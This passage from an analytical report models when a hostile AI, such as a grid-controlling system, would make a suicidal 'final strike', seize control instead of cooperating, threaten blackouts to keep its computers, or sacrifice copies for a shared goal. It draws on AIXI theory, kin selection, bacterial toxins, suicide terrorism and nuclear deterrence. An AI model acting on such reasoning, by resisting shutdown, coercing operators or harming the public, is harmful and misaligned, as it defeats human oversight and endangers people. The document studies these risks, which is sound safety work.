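In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) analyse death mathematically for reinforcement learning agents. Such an agent repeatedly takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and tries to maximise its total future reward. The paper is mainly about AIXI, an idealised agent that could learn any environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI itself.

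Normally, the probabilities of everything that might happen next add up to 1, but the probabilities AIXI assigns can add up to less. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to seeing a green light next and 0.3 to seeing a red one, the missing 0.1 is the probability that it will see nothing and never act again.

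An agent that maximises expected reward provably treats a death after which it receives nothing exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero, because neither adds anything to its expected reward. The agent's designers therefore don't have to specify that death is worth zero.

If death is worth 0, whether an agent avoids it depends on whether its other rewards are above or below zero. An agent that can collect 0.6 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, has a future worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, so it avoids an action that would certainly kill it. If 1 is subtracted from every reward it can receive, living gives −0.4 per step and is worth −4 in total. Death is still worth 0, so the agent takes the fatal action at once.

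Martin and colleagues prove both results for an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, and at least one action has an expected value above zero, it never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, because every option becomes worse by the same amount. Here the subtraction lowers the value of everything except death. Scoring a system from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0 ranks its performance in the same way, but an agent of this kind would avoid death under the first scale and seek it under the second.

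They also show that AIXI becomes overconfident about its safety. Each time it survives a risk, it lowers its estimate of the danger, and it can't learn from the only event that could correct it, its own death. Its estimate of the danger on the path it actually takes therefore falls towards zero, whatever the true danger is. It may still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. A hostile system that learned this way would overestimate how long it had left, and so would wait too long before making a final strike.

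Martin and colleagues warn against assuming that every agent will behave like this, because any agent people build will be computable and may behave differently. They suggest negative rewards could make a system destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

### Reward received and preferences about the world

An agent like AIXI places no value on anything that happens after its death, including what happens to other people. Suppose the grid system is such an agent and is rewarded for every minute the lights are off. If the operators delete it ten minutes into a three-week blackout, it receives about one three-thousandth of the reward that the whole blackout would have brought it, and the deaths and damage after its deletion add nothing.

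Other agents have preferences about the world and value what happens whether or not they are there to observe it. The woman who buried $3 for a stranger to find had such a preference, since she expected to die without learning who found it. Mao's utility function also represents preferences of this kind, because it assigns values to states in which the system is switched off. If the grid system had preferences about the world and wanted the country to suffer, all three weeks of the blackout would count in favour of striking.

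Only an agent with preferences about the world can gain by sacrificing itself for harm that happens after its destruction. The formula for spite, x − s × y, assumes such preferences because it counts the victim's loss no matter who sees it. Two systems, one with such preferences and one without, could therefore do the same harm for years but respond in opposite ways to a chance to make a final strike that would destroy them.

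An agent that cares only about the reward it receives could accept destruction to do something harmful if it received enough reward before it was destroyed. It could also do so if it expected only negative rewards for as long as it kept running. In that case, if causing a national blackout were the only way to make its operators delete it, it would cause one, even though it didn't care about the blackout itself.

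We can't tell from how a system is rewarded which kind of agent it will become. Goldstein and Robinson discuss a system that developers reward for pressing its shutdown button. It might come to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing. Similarly, a system rewarded for defeating its rivals might come to value either the reward or the defeats. Both kinds of system would behave alike as long as every defeat brought a reward. We could learn more by seeing whether a system would give up something now for an effect that came only after its deletion.

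### When a final strike pays

We can now compare a final strike with the future it would cost. The following model and its numbers are illustrations, not published results.

Let each period be a month. If the grid system holds back, it gains b for its own purposes each month and does harm h to others, perhaps through small outages that look like accidents. With a spite weight of s, it values the month at b + sh. It reaches the next month still able to strike with probability q. Otherwise, the operators have deleted, replaced or retrained it, or have fixed the weakness it planned to use, and it gets nothing more. It discounts each further month by a factor d. Holding back forever is worth

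(b + sh) + dq(b + sh) + (dq)²(b + sh) + … = (b + sh)/(1 − dq)

A final strike does harm H and ends the system, so it is worth sH. The system strikes if

sH > (b + sh)/(1 − dq)

This condition stays the same if the agent can also strike later. Nothing in the model changes from month to month, so if striking now is better than never striking, it is also better than striking next month.

For b = h = 1 and d = 0.99, the table shows how much harm a strike must do before the system would choose it.

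| Spite weight | q = 0.99 | q = 0.5 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 553 | 22 | 11 |
| s = 2 | 75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| s without limit | 50 | 2 | 1 |

With s = 2 and a 1% monthly risk of losing its chance to strike, the system strikes only if the blackout would do more harm than about 75 months of small outages. That threshold falls to about three months of outages if the risk is 50%, and to one and a half months if the system knows that this is its last month.

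The bottom row describes a malicious player. As s grows without bound, the system's own gains stop mattering and the condition becomes

H > h/(1 − dq)

At q = 0.99, the threshold is still about 50. A malicious system can do a unit of harm every month until it is destroyed, so extreme spite alone doesn't produce self-sacrifice. Increasing spite from s = 2 to unlimited lowers the threshold by only a third, while reducing q from 0.99 to 0.5 lowers it by 96%.

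This result depends on the system being able to do harm while it survives. If h = 0, the threshold is b/(s(1 − dq)), which shrinks towards zero as s grows. With s = 100 and q = 0.99, the threshold is about 51 if the system can cause small outages and about 0.5 if it can't. If the operators prevented every small outage but left the large blackout possible, a very spiteful system would have almost no reason to wait.

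The operators could also provoke a strike by announcing that they will replace the system next month, because q would fall to zero. The students in Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment behaved similarly when they destroyed more of their partners' money in the final round, although in earlier rounds they had risked retaliation rather than their lives.

The threshold is much higher for a system that is sure it can still strike at the moment the operators attack it. Perhaps a hidden program will black out the country as soon as the system goes offline. By then the system has nothing left to lose, so any spite at all is enough to make it strike. (Whether a system without spite would carry out such a threat is a harder question.) Waiting no longer puts the strike at risk, and the only cost of delay is the discount. The system strikes first only if

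H > (b + sh)/(s(1 − d))

With the same numbers and s = 2, the threshold is 3/(2 × 0.01) = 150, whatever q is. Each month the system waits, it gains 3 units and loses 1% of the value of the strike, so it attacks first only if the strike is worth more than 300 units to it, which at s = 2 means a harm of more than 150. When q = 0.5, being sure of retaliation raises the threshold from 3 to 150, while being 90% sure raises it only to about 25. A secure ability to retaliate makes the system less likely to attack first, but it still causes the blackout when the operators try to shut it down.

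If developers removed a hostile system's attachment to its own existence, it might be less likely to resist shutdown, but it would also have less to lose from a final strike. In the same model, suppose the system with s = 2 and q = 0.99 also values existing for its own sake at 3 units a month, as much as everything else it gets from a month. Its threshold is then about 151. Making it existentially indifferent in Mao's sense would halve the threshold to about 75.

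If life is bad enough by the system's own standards that b + sh is negative, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative too. The system would then make a final strike even if the strike did no harm, just to end its own existence, unless it had an easier way to do that. This case corresponds to Martin and colleagues' agent with negative rewards.

A system with no spite (s = 0) gains nothing from the harm itself, but the strike may still serve its goal. If the strike is worth G towards that goal, the system strikes when G is greater than b/(1 − dq), which is about 50 when b = 1 and q = 0.99. The system whose goal is to finish its calculation could easily meet this condition, since finishing may be worth more to it than anything it could do afterwards.

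The model also assumes that the strike always works, always destroys the system, and does the same harm whenever it comes. If the strike worked only half the time, the threshold would double. If the harm it could do grew by more than about 2% a month, the system with q = 0.99 would always prefer to wait, however spiteful it was, because the growth would outweigh the combined effect of the discount and the risk. This could describe a system that is gaining access to more of the grid, which might become dangerous only when the growth stopped. Like the linear spite formula, the model also treats each further unit of harm as equally valuable to the system. If further units were worth less, a single large strike would lose more of its appeal than a series of small outages.

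### Taking control instead

A hostile system may have a third option, which is to seize control and survive. Saklakov's preprint compares this with cooperation. An AI system receives a reward r at every step, discounts by γ, and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step. If it cooperates, its future is worth

r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

This is the value of holding back in the final-strike model, with b = r, s = 0, d = γ and q = 1 − p. If the system confronts its operators instead, it pays a cost C once and then collects its reward forever without any risk of shutdown, which is worth

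γr/(1 − γ) − C

With a reward of r = 1, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of p = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and fighting is worth 99 − C, where C is the loss from fighting. The system therefore fights if C is below 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it fights only if C is below about 3.74. With γ = 0.5, it never fights, even at a 50% risk of shutdown, because it gives too little weight to future rewards. If C = 0 and p = 0.01, any system with γ above about 0.91 will fight.

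A more patient system therefore has more to gain from taking over, but also more to lose from a final strike. A higher risk of shutdown encourages both kinds of attack because it reduces the value of cooperating.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability k, and failure means destruction, then with γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and no other cost, confronting is worth 99k. This exceeds the 50.25 from not confronting only if k is above about 51%. At a cost of 10, the system needs a 61% chance of success. Those odds are demanding for a system that has to overcome a whole society, so Saklakov's conclusion that misaligned systems will almost inevitably have an incentive to fight depends heavily on the assumption that takeovers always succeed.

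He also argues that peace is unstable whenever the system would lose nothing by fighting, because the humans will anticipate an attack and shut it down first. This argument treats p as fixed, although the humans choose it. Under his formula, a system that faced no risk of shutdown would value cooperation at 100 and confrontation at 99 − C, so it would prefer peace. A believable promise never to shut it down would therefore remove its reason to fight. But that promise would be reckless if the system were spiteful, because it could keep doing harm indefinitely.

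Adding Saklakov's takeover to the final-strike model can raise the amount of harm a final strike must do to be the better choice. Suppose that the system with s = 2, b = h = 1 and d = q = 0.99 could do the same monthly harm after a takeover as before. If the takeover were certain to succeed and involved no losses, it would be worth 297 to the system, and a final strike would have to do harm above 148.5, instead of 75, to be the better choice. If the takeover had only a 50% chance of success, it would be worth slightly less than holding back, so the threshold would still be 75.

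## Suicidal attack in nature and in war

In the final-strike model, a single agent weighs its own future against the harm it could do. But most suicidal attackers we can observe, such as bacteria, insects and human bombers, belong to groups that survive them. Evolutionary biologists have explained how natural selection can favour dying for a group, and the same mathematics explains how it can favour dying to hurt a rival.

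### Hamilton's rule

A gene spreads if its effects leave more copies of it in the next generation. Those copies can come from the individual that acts or from anyone else who carries the gene. In the 1960s, the biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed this as a rule. Selection favours a behaviour if

R × B > C

where C is the number of offspring the behaviour costs the actor, B is the number it adds for the recipient, and R is the relatedness between the two. Suppose an animal that could still have had two offspring dies defending its full sisters, for whom R is 1/2. If the sisters have five more offspring between them as a result, R × B is 2.5, and a gene for this sacrifice spreads. If they have only three more, R × B is 1.5, and selection works against it.

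Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the actor's gene. *Sperm Sociality* gives the example of a gene with two equally common variants. Two unrelated people have the same variant with probability 1/2, and two sisters with probability 3/4. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* puts this on a scale where the average is 0 and certainty is 1:

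R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that the actor and recipient share the variant, and Q̄ is that probability for two random members of the population. For the sisters, R = (3/4 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 1/2.

Q can also be below average. If it is 0.4 when the average is 0.5, R is −0.2, and every offspring this recipient has makes the actor's gene rarer. Suppose the actor gives up one offspring to destroy ten of the recipient's. B is then −10, so R × B is 2, which exceeds the cost of 1, and selection favours the attack. Biologists call this spite. They define it by lost offspring, not motive, so the term can apply to bacteria.

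Hamilton doubted that animals often harm themselves in order to harm others. If an animal harms others at random in a population of N, its average relatedness to them is −1/(N − 1). In a population of 11 that is −0.1, so natural selection would favour the behaviour only if the animal destroyed more than ten offspring for each one it gave up. In a population of 1,001, it would have to destroy more than a thousand. *Developments in the theory of social evolution* (Gardner, 2004) quotes Hamilton's description of spite as the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

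Edward O. Wilson suggested another route in 1975. The victim can be of average relatedness, or even somewhat related to the attacker, as long as the harm helps a third party who is closer. If R₁ is the attacker's relatedness to the victim, R₂ its relatedness to the third party, and D the third party's gain, the rule becomes

R₁ × B + R₂ × D > C

When an attacker is unrelated to its victim (R₁ = 0), natural selection favors an attack that leaves the attacker with one fewer offspring but lets a full sister have three more, because 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1.

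In many insect colonies, workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which leaves more food for the queen's sons. Workers are more closely related to these brothers than to their nephews, the other workers' sons, so the behaviour looks like Wilson's kind of spite. Gardner points out that the eggs compete mainly with each other. A nephew is less related to the worker than the average egg in the colony is, so its relatedness is negative and eating it also fits Hamilton's version. The two versions are partly different ways of counting the same effects.

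### Local rivals

In their chapter on spite, Gardner and Stuart West argue that Hamilton was right about small populations, but that the relevant population is an animal's competitors, who may be few even when the species is numerous.

Suppose two strains of bacteria have 100 cells each on a patch of food that can support 200. Ten cells of one strain burst and release a toxin that kills 50 cells of the other, leaving the attacking strain with 90 cells and its rival with 50. If both grow at the same rate until the patch is full again, the attacking strain ends up with about 129 cells, 29 more than it started with. But if the survivors scatter across a field with millions of cells from other strains, the attacking strain has 90 cells competing there instead of 100, and the other strains take nearly all the room that the dead rivals would have used.

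Gardner and his colleagues derive a formula for the relatedness between a toxin-producing cell and its victims. If a is the proportion of competition that is local, and k is the proportion of the local group that are clones of the producer, then

R = −ak/(1 − ak)

If all competition is local and half the group are clones, R is −1, so a cell should give up one offspring if doing so destroys more than one of its victims' offspring. If only half the competition is local, R is −1/3. If no competition is local, R is zero and releasing the toxin brings no benefit.

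Toxin production should peak when clones make up an intermediate share of the group, because the size of R increases with the proportion of clones while the number of possible victims falls. With a = 0.5, the size of R multiplied by the share of the group that the toxin can kill is about 0.05 when 10% of the group are clones, 0.17 when half are, and 0.08 when 90% are. A rare strain that kills its neighbours mostly makes room for other strains, and a strain that has nearly filled the patch has few competitors left to kill.

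Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested both predictions in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They started with equal overall numbers of two strains of a common bacterium, one of which produced a toxin that could kill the other. In some populations each test tube held only one strain, and in others every tube held both. To make competition local, they had each tube contribute equally to the next generation, however many cells it had produced. To make competition more global, they mixed the cells from all the tubes before starting the next generation.

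After five rounds, the producers had done best where the strains shared tubes and competition was local. Sharing tubes mattered more than local competition, and the producers gained from it even when competition was global. When the strains grew apart and competition was global, the other strain took over every population, because it grew faster and never met the toxin. Cells may not have to burst to release this toxin, so the experiment is better evidence about costly harm than about suicide. Outside the laboratory, *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* reports the predicted peak in natural populations, using winter harshness as a stand-in for relatedness.

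Selection can favour harm in this way only if the attacker spares its relatives. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, model a population of fixed size, where each offspring that one individual loses leaves a place for another's. They measure the attacker's relatedness to its victims against its relatedness to those who fill the vacant places. If it attacks at random, it is equally related to both groups, so R is zero and spite can't evolve. Random harm can still evolve when the attacker or its offspring get enough of the vacant places, but then it is selfish rather than spiteful. Patel and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known model of animals that hold larger territories than they need, apparently to deprive others. The predicted territory size stayed the same, but the animals in the model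 were holding the extra territory for their own benefit.

An attacker that dies can't use a vacant place itself, so unless it already has offspring nearby, its other relatives have to benefit. In some parasitic wasps, the mother typically lays one male and one female egg in a host insect, and each egg divides into many genetically identical larvae. A few larvae, mostly female, develop early, never reproduce, and kill siblings of the opposite sex. This leaves more of the host for their identical sisters to eat.

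### Bacteria that burst

Many strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make toxins called colicins that kill closely related strains. The genes for a colicin come with a gene for immunity to it, so the producer's clones are safe. But a cell can release the toxin only by making another protein that ruptures the membrane and kills the cell.

When a strain grows alone, only a small fraction of its cells switch on these genes. DNA damage makes many more cells switch them on, and some colicins work by damaging DNA. A strain attacked with such a colicin can therefore respond with its own. In *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) wanted to know how many cells kill themselves in this kind of retaliation. They couldn't find out just by counting dead cells, because the rival's toxin kills cells too.

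The researchers used two colours to distinguish cells killed by the rival's toxin from cells that burst. They gave the cells a gene that made them glow green when their colicin genes switched on. They also added a dye, shown in magenta, that can enter a cell only through a broken membrane. The rival's toxin, colicin E8, destroys a cell's DNA but leaves the membrane intact, so a cell that it killed stopped dividing without taking up the dye. A cell that burst grew greener for about 50 minutes, then leaked its green protein as the dye came in.

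Granato and Foster exposed the cells to various dilutions of liquid from a culture of the rival strain and tracked 7,985 cells for up to six hours. At full strength, the toxin killed most cells before they could respond, and only 6.3% burst. At 1% strength, an average of 84.7% burst, and in one run about 95% did. At still lower doses, more cells survived and divided, and the proportion that burst fell to 21.9%.

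The same pattern appeared across space when the two strains grew side by side as thin colonies. At the edge facing the rival, 75.5% of cells burst within six hours. About half a millimetre further in, where the toxin presumably built up more slowly, 97.3% did. Beyond 1.2 millimetres, 0.8% did. In thicker, denser colonies, bursting again peaked a short distance behind the edge, at about 94% to 96% of the biomass.

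To find out how much the cells lost by bursting, Granato and Foster repeated the first experiment with a genetically identical strain that lacked only the colicin genes and so could not burst. At the dose that had caused mass suicide, the great majority of these cells still died. The cells that burst had therefore lost very little, since the rival's toxin would almost certainly have killed them anyway.

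In Hamilton's rule, this makes C very small. Suppose a healthy cell can expect two descendants and a poisoned cell 0.05. Clones have R = 1, so selection favours bursting only if it adds more descendants to the rest of the strain than the cell would have had, which means more than two for the healthy cell but only more than 0.05 for the poisoned one. If the poisoned cell has no clones nearby, bursting brings it no genetic benefit, however small C is. Selection therefore favours suicidal attack most strongly in individuals that would leave few descendants anyway and whose relatives will gain from the attack.

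Granato and Foster measured the harm to the colony more directly than the benefit. They found that mass suicide removed nearly every cell from the colony's edge and slowed its spread into new territory. They inferred from the layout of the colonies that clones further back could benefit when the front line poisons the rival. Bacteria don't always retaliate when attacked, because some colicins kill by making holes in the membrane without triggering the victim's own toxin.

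Social insects seem to follow the same rule. A honeybee worker often dies when she stings an intruder, and workers of one ant species rupture their bodies to cover an enemy in sticky fluid. Granato and Foster note that old workers, who have the least left to contribute to the colony, carry out the mass suicidal attacks seen in insects. They contrast these insects with lemmings, which do not commit mass suicide, despite the legend, and would have no evolutionary reason to.

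Biologists disagree about whether to call toxin release spite. Gardner does because the producer reduces its own fitness to harm victims to which it is negatively related. Brown, West and colleagues (2009), in *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention*, also list these toxins among harmful or spiteful traits. Hashem and Van Impe (2022), in *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms*, use the language of spite too, but add that toxin production is cooperative towards the producer's clones. When space is limited, the same act can harm one strain and help another, which is why *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013) treats populations of this kind as the hardest case for telling the two apart. Neither label fits a doomed cell well, because both require the actor to lose a real amount of fitness and a doomed cell has almost none to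 lose.

For predicting behaviour, it is more useful to ask whether the attack would continue if nobody gained from it. Selection would remove suicidal toxin release from a strain whose clones never benefited. In this report's terms, the harm is a means, so these bacteria are poor evidence that nature produces agents that value harm for its own sake. Watson and colleagues describe examples of spite in the biological sense as extraordinarily rare, partly because it is hard to rule out a later benefit to the attacker. An animal with a brain could still evolve a desire to hurt outsiders if doing so had usually helped its relatives, and that desire might persist where it helps nobody.

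### Human suicide attacks

Human bombers are seldom close relatives of the people they claim to fight for, so genetic relatedness can't explain their attacks in the same way. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* replaces relatedness with one person's stake in another's fortunes. If I believe, rightly or wrongly, that whatever is good for you is bad for me or my group, I may accept a loss to hurt you, expecting my side to benefit eventually.

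The political scientist Robert Pape argued that suicide attacks follow a strategy of this sort. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), he counted 188 attacks between 1980 and 2001 and found that about 95% belonged to organised campaigns. The campaigns mostly aimed to make democracies withdraw forces from territory the attackers regarded as their homeland. Pape thought the method had spread because it worked, and he linked six of the eleven completed campaigns to significant concessions.

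Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, objected that Pape had collected only cases in which suicide attacks took place. In an invented example, 18 out of 20 suicide campaigns target democracies. If 180 out of 200 conflicts without suicide attacks also involve democracies, then one conflict in eleven produces a suicide campaign, whether or not the target is a democracy. If only 20 of those 200 involve democracies, then 47% of conflicts with democracies produce a suicide campaign, compared with 1% of other conflicts. The 20 suicide campaigns are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether being a democracy makes a country more likely to face one. To interpret Pape's figure of six successes out of eleven, we likewise need to know how often comparable campaigns succeeded without suicide attacks.

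The objection does not undermine Pape's description of the attacks. If nearly all of them belong to campaigns, we need to explain both why an organisation would choose this method and why a person would agree to carry it out.

Eli Berman and David Laitin (2008) argue in *Religion, terrorism and public goods* that suicide attacks are most useful to an organisation against hard targets, which are so well defended that ordinary attackers would probably be caught. Suppose, again for illustration, that a raid on a soft target succeeds 80% of the time and the organisation loses a fighter 10% of the time. That is eight successes for every fighter lost, whereas a suicide attack can achieve at most one. Against a hard target, a raid might succeed 5% of the time and lose a fighter 90% of the time, so the organisation would lose about 18 fighters for every success. With suicide attacks that work half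 the time, it would lose only two. When the organisation would probably have lost the attacker anyway, the attacker's death adds little to its losses, much as bursting adds little to the losses of a poisoned strain.

The organisation also has to trust its members, since anyone who knows about an attack could sell the plan to the other side. Berman and Laitin think that some radical religious groups solve this problem by operating as clubs. They demand sacrifices, such as years of religious study, that put off weakly committed people, and they provide welfare and mutual aid that members would lose by leaving. This could explain why groups that provide social services are often especially deadly, without assuming that their theology is more violent. The evidence is a correlation across a few organisations, which also differ in other ways, including how much popular support they have.

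None of this gives the bomber a reason to die. A cell's clones carry its genes, so there is no evolutionary conflict between the cell and its strain. But a bomber has a life apart from the organisation and gives up all of it, while the organisation loses one member.

In *Suicide-bombing as inter-generational investment* (2005), the economist Jean-Paul Azam treats the bomber's decision as an extreme form of saving. Parents who save give up some consumption so that their children will have more. The bomber gives up all future consumption to raise the chance that the next generation will enjoy some public good, such as an independent state. Azam uses this to explain why bombers often come from educated and fairly prosperous families, a pattern that counts against the view that suicide attackers have nothing to live for. People with little to lose give up less by attacking, but a person with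 a lot to lose may still attack if the cause matters enough.

Azam's explanation has a difficulty, because an independent state benefits the children of people who stayed at home as much as it benefits the bomber's own. Suppose one attack raises the chance of independence by one in a thousand. A bomber who cares only about his own children would have to value their independence at more than a thousand times his own life. If he instead cares about a million children, and values independence for each at 0.2% of his own life, then independence is worth 2,000 lives to him, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is worth two. A small concern for each of many people can therefore justify his death, just as a small spite weight on each of 50 million victims could justify the blackout.

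Revenge, loyalty to comrades, or money and honour for the family could also lead a bomber to accept death. A bomber who expects to go to paradise may believe he is giving up very little. An organisation can use people with any of these motives, so we can infer little from its strategy about whether a particular bomber wanted to hurt the victims or accepted their deaths as a means.

### Self-sacrifice among copies

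An AI system could combine features of the strain and the organisation. Suppose a thousand copies of the grid system run in different control centres, all with the goal of keeping the whole country short of power. If one copy attacks and the operators delete it, the other 999 keep pursuing that goal. The only loss is what the deleted copy would have contributed, or a few minutes of its work if the others can start a replacement from the stored weights.

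The poisoned cell loses little by bursting because it has no future. An AI copy can also lose little by being deleted, even if it has years of useful work ahead, because another copy can do that work. Many copies will have little future to lose anyway, since operators often start one for a single task and stop it when the task is done.

Carl Shulman (2010) applied this kind of reasoning to software in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. An emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Its owner could copy it cheaply, and the copies would then have different experiences. Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. This readiness could let them act together in ways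 that ordinary people can't. Shulman thought this could make it easier for such groups to override human values, but could also help solve problems of global coordination.

An emulation would presumably start with a human fear of death, so a superorganism would have to be built from unusual people or from people who had come to think of their copies as themselves. An AI system trained from scratch might never have that fear. Shulman's argument is about what competition would favour, but it does not show that any existing system would behave this way.

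The comparison with bacteria also leaves out how the operators might respond. A rival strain can kill the cells its toxin reaches, but operators who trace an attack to the model can delete every copy and the stored weights. Suppose the attack is worth 5 units to the shared goal, one copy's future work is worth 0.1, and the work of all the copies together is worth 100. If p is the probability that the operators respond by deleting everything, the attack is worthwhile only if 5 is greater than about 0.1 + 100p, which means p must be below 4.9%. If the operators are certain to delete everything, a thousand copies are in the same position as a single agent considering a final strike, because none of them would survive the attack.

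Copies may also stop sharing a goal. Two cells of the same strain remain almost identical genetically whatever happens to them, but two copies of an AI system may receive different instructions, keep different memories or undergo further training. Suppose a copy values each unit of another copy's success at w units of its own. It will give up 1 unit of its own success to add 2 units to the other's only if w is greater than 0.5. This calculation has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with w in place of R, but we can't find w by comparing the copies' weights as we might compare genes, because a copy's goal can also depend on its recent instructions. A group could limit the drift by regularly replacing its members with fresh copies of the original, but it would lose whatever they had learned.

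Even identical copies of an AI may be unwilling to die for each other if their goal refers to themselves. Identical twins who both want the last seat in a lifeboat have the same desire in one sense, but only one can satisfy it. A thousand copies that each want the country to be dark share one goal, but if each wants to receive a reward for darkness, they have a thousand different goals. Bacteria avoid this problem because a cell doesn't need to want anything, and natural selection depends on how many copies of a gene exist, wherever they are.

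A copy of the AI that wants the country to be dark should stop itself if that would free computing power for another copy that would cause a longer blackout. A copy that wants its own reward should refuse, though it could accept if it understood "me" to include every copy. Deletion would then threaten it only if the operators could reach all the copies.

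## Retaliation that gains nothing

Retaliation after a devastating attack may help nobody, whereas a bacterium that bursts can help its clones, and a suicide bomber may expect his cause to outlive him. A country that has lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the attacker's, yet nuclear powers have long depended on their enemies' fear that they would do it anyway.

The grid system could be in a similar position. We found earlier that a spiteful system will wait much longer before striking first if it is sure it can strike back. It would strike back because it wants the harm, whereas a system without spite has to convince its operators that it would retaliate even though it will have no reason to.

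### A threat that nobody believes

Suppose the system cares only about its calculations, and the operators are considering taking away most of its computers. It warns them that it would respond with a blackout severe enough to ruin them, after which the government would delete every copy of it. Here are some invented payoffs, in a common unit, with ruin and deletion both counting as 0:

| Outcome | Operators | System |
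|---|---|---|
| The operators leave the computers alone | 6 | 8 |
| They take the computers and the system gives way | 10 | 3 |
| They take the computers and the system causes the blackout | 0 | 0 |

We can predict the outcome by starting with the last move. Once the operators have taken the computers, the system gets 3 if it gives way and 0 if it retaliates, so it gives way. The operators can work this out in advance, so they expect 10 if they take the computers and 6 if they don't, and they take them. Game theorists say the system's threat is not credible, because the system would have no reason to carry it out when the time came.

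Words alone can't make a threat of retaliation credible. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a threat requires a sacrifice from whoever makes it only if it fails, whereas a promise requires one if it succeeds. A selfish system would therefore make the same threat whether or not it meant it, so the operators learn nothing from hearing it.

They don't need to be certain that the system would retaliate, though. If they think it would with probability r, taking the computers is worth 10(1 − r) to them, which is less than 6 when r is above 0.4. The system needs some way to convince them that r is above 0.4.

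If the operators were planning to delete the system completely, it would get 0 whether it retaliated or not, and we could not predict its choice by reasoning backward. A slight preference could then determine what it did. For example, the system might leave the power on in case somebody else finished its calculations.

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with observing that someone trying to deter an attack may gain from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. In our game, the system gets 3 units instead of 8 because it is able to give way.

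### Removing the choice

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme way to remove the option of giving in. A doomsday machine, buried deep underground, would be able to kill everyone on Earth. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Because retaliation would be automatic, an attacker couldn't hope that the survivors would decide against it. In our game, a similar device would leave the operators to choose between 6 and 0.

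Kahn objected to the machine because nobody could control it, and a single fault or misunderstanding could kill everyone. An automatic device also deters only those who know about it and believe that nobody can switch it off.

The Soviet Union built something less extreme. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and was designed to send launch orders to the country's nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. A small crew in a bunker had to make the final decision. They were to launch only if the leadership had given permission in advance, they had lost contact with the leadership, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. The Soviet authorities considered making the system fully automatic, with no crew, but decided against it.

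The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have deterred the United States the way Kahn's machine was supposed to. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described it as a restraint on his own side. Leaders who trusted the system to retaliate after their deaths could wait to see whether a warning of attack was false, instead of launching at once.

A device can also make retaliation likely without making it certain. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two climbers are roped together near a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where both might slip.

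The grid system could do something similar by making the network unstable. Suppose that after losing its computers it can create a 5% risk of the ruinous blackout, and that the operators might respond by returning the computers. If b is the probability that they do, taking the risk is worth 0.95 × (8b + 3(1 − b)). This is more than the 3 units the system gets by giving way if b is above about 3%. So a selfish system that would never choose certain destruction could still believably choose a small risk of it. But if the operators hold out and the system repeats the step ten times, the total risk of the blackout reaches 40%.

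In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) thought that nuclear powers hardly needed to arrange such risks. An enemy can't know what a country would do once it was angry, and a country with a large arsenal can easily frighten others. An AI system that controls a power grid might also be able to do so.

### Reputation and revenge

An agent that expects many disputes may carry out a costly threat so that others will believe the next one. A company that cuts its prices to punish a rival loses money this year, but it may scare off other rivals for a decade. In such cases retaliation gains something, so backward reasoning no longer rules it out.

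A reputation for retaliating is of little use to an agent that would be destroyed by retaliating, because it has no later disputes to win. It can still be useful if the agent leaves others like it behind. Suppose a thousand copies of the grid system share one goal, and one copy loses 3 units by retaliating. If this persuades the operators to leave one other copy's computers alone, the shared goal gains 5 units. Retaliation fails to help the goal if the operators respond by deleting every copy.

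A real taste for revenge can deter others even when an agent has no copies and no future. The economist Robert Frank made this case in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one example, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Smith knows that Jones is selfish, he will steal the briefcase, because Jones will let the theft go. But if Smith knows that Jones would go to court out of anger, he won't steal it, and Jones never loses the $300.

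In our game, giving way is worth 3 − 10s to a system with a spite weight of s, and retaliating is worth 0, so the system retaliates if s is above 0.3. Being left alone is worth 8 − 6s, which falls below 0 when s is above 4/3, and the system would then cause the blackout even if the operators never touched its computers. Spite therefore protects the system only when s is between 0.3 and 4/3. Above that range, operators who know that the system will attack anyway have no reason to hold back.

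This upper limit does not apply to a vengeful system, because such a system values the operators' losses only after they have wronged it. But the system decides what counts as a wrong. If it mistook routine maintenance for the theft of its computers, it would retaliate against operators who thought they were leaving it alone.

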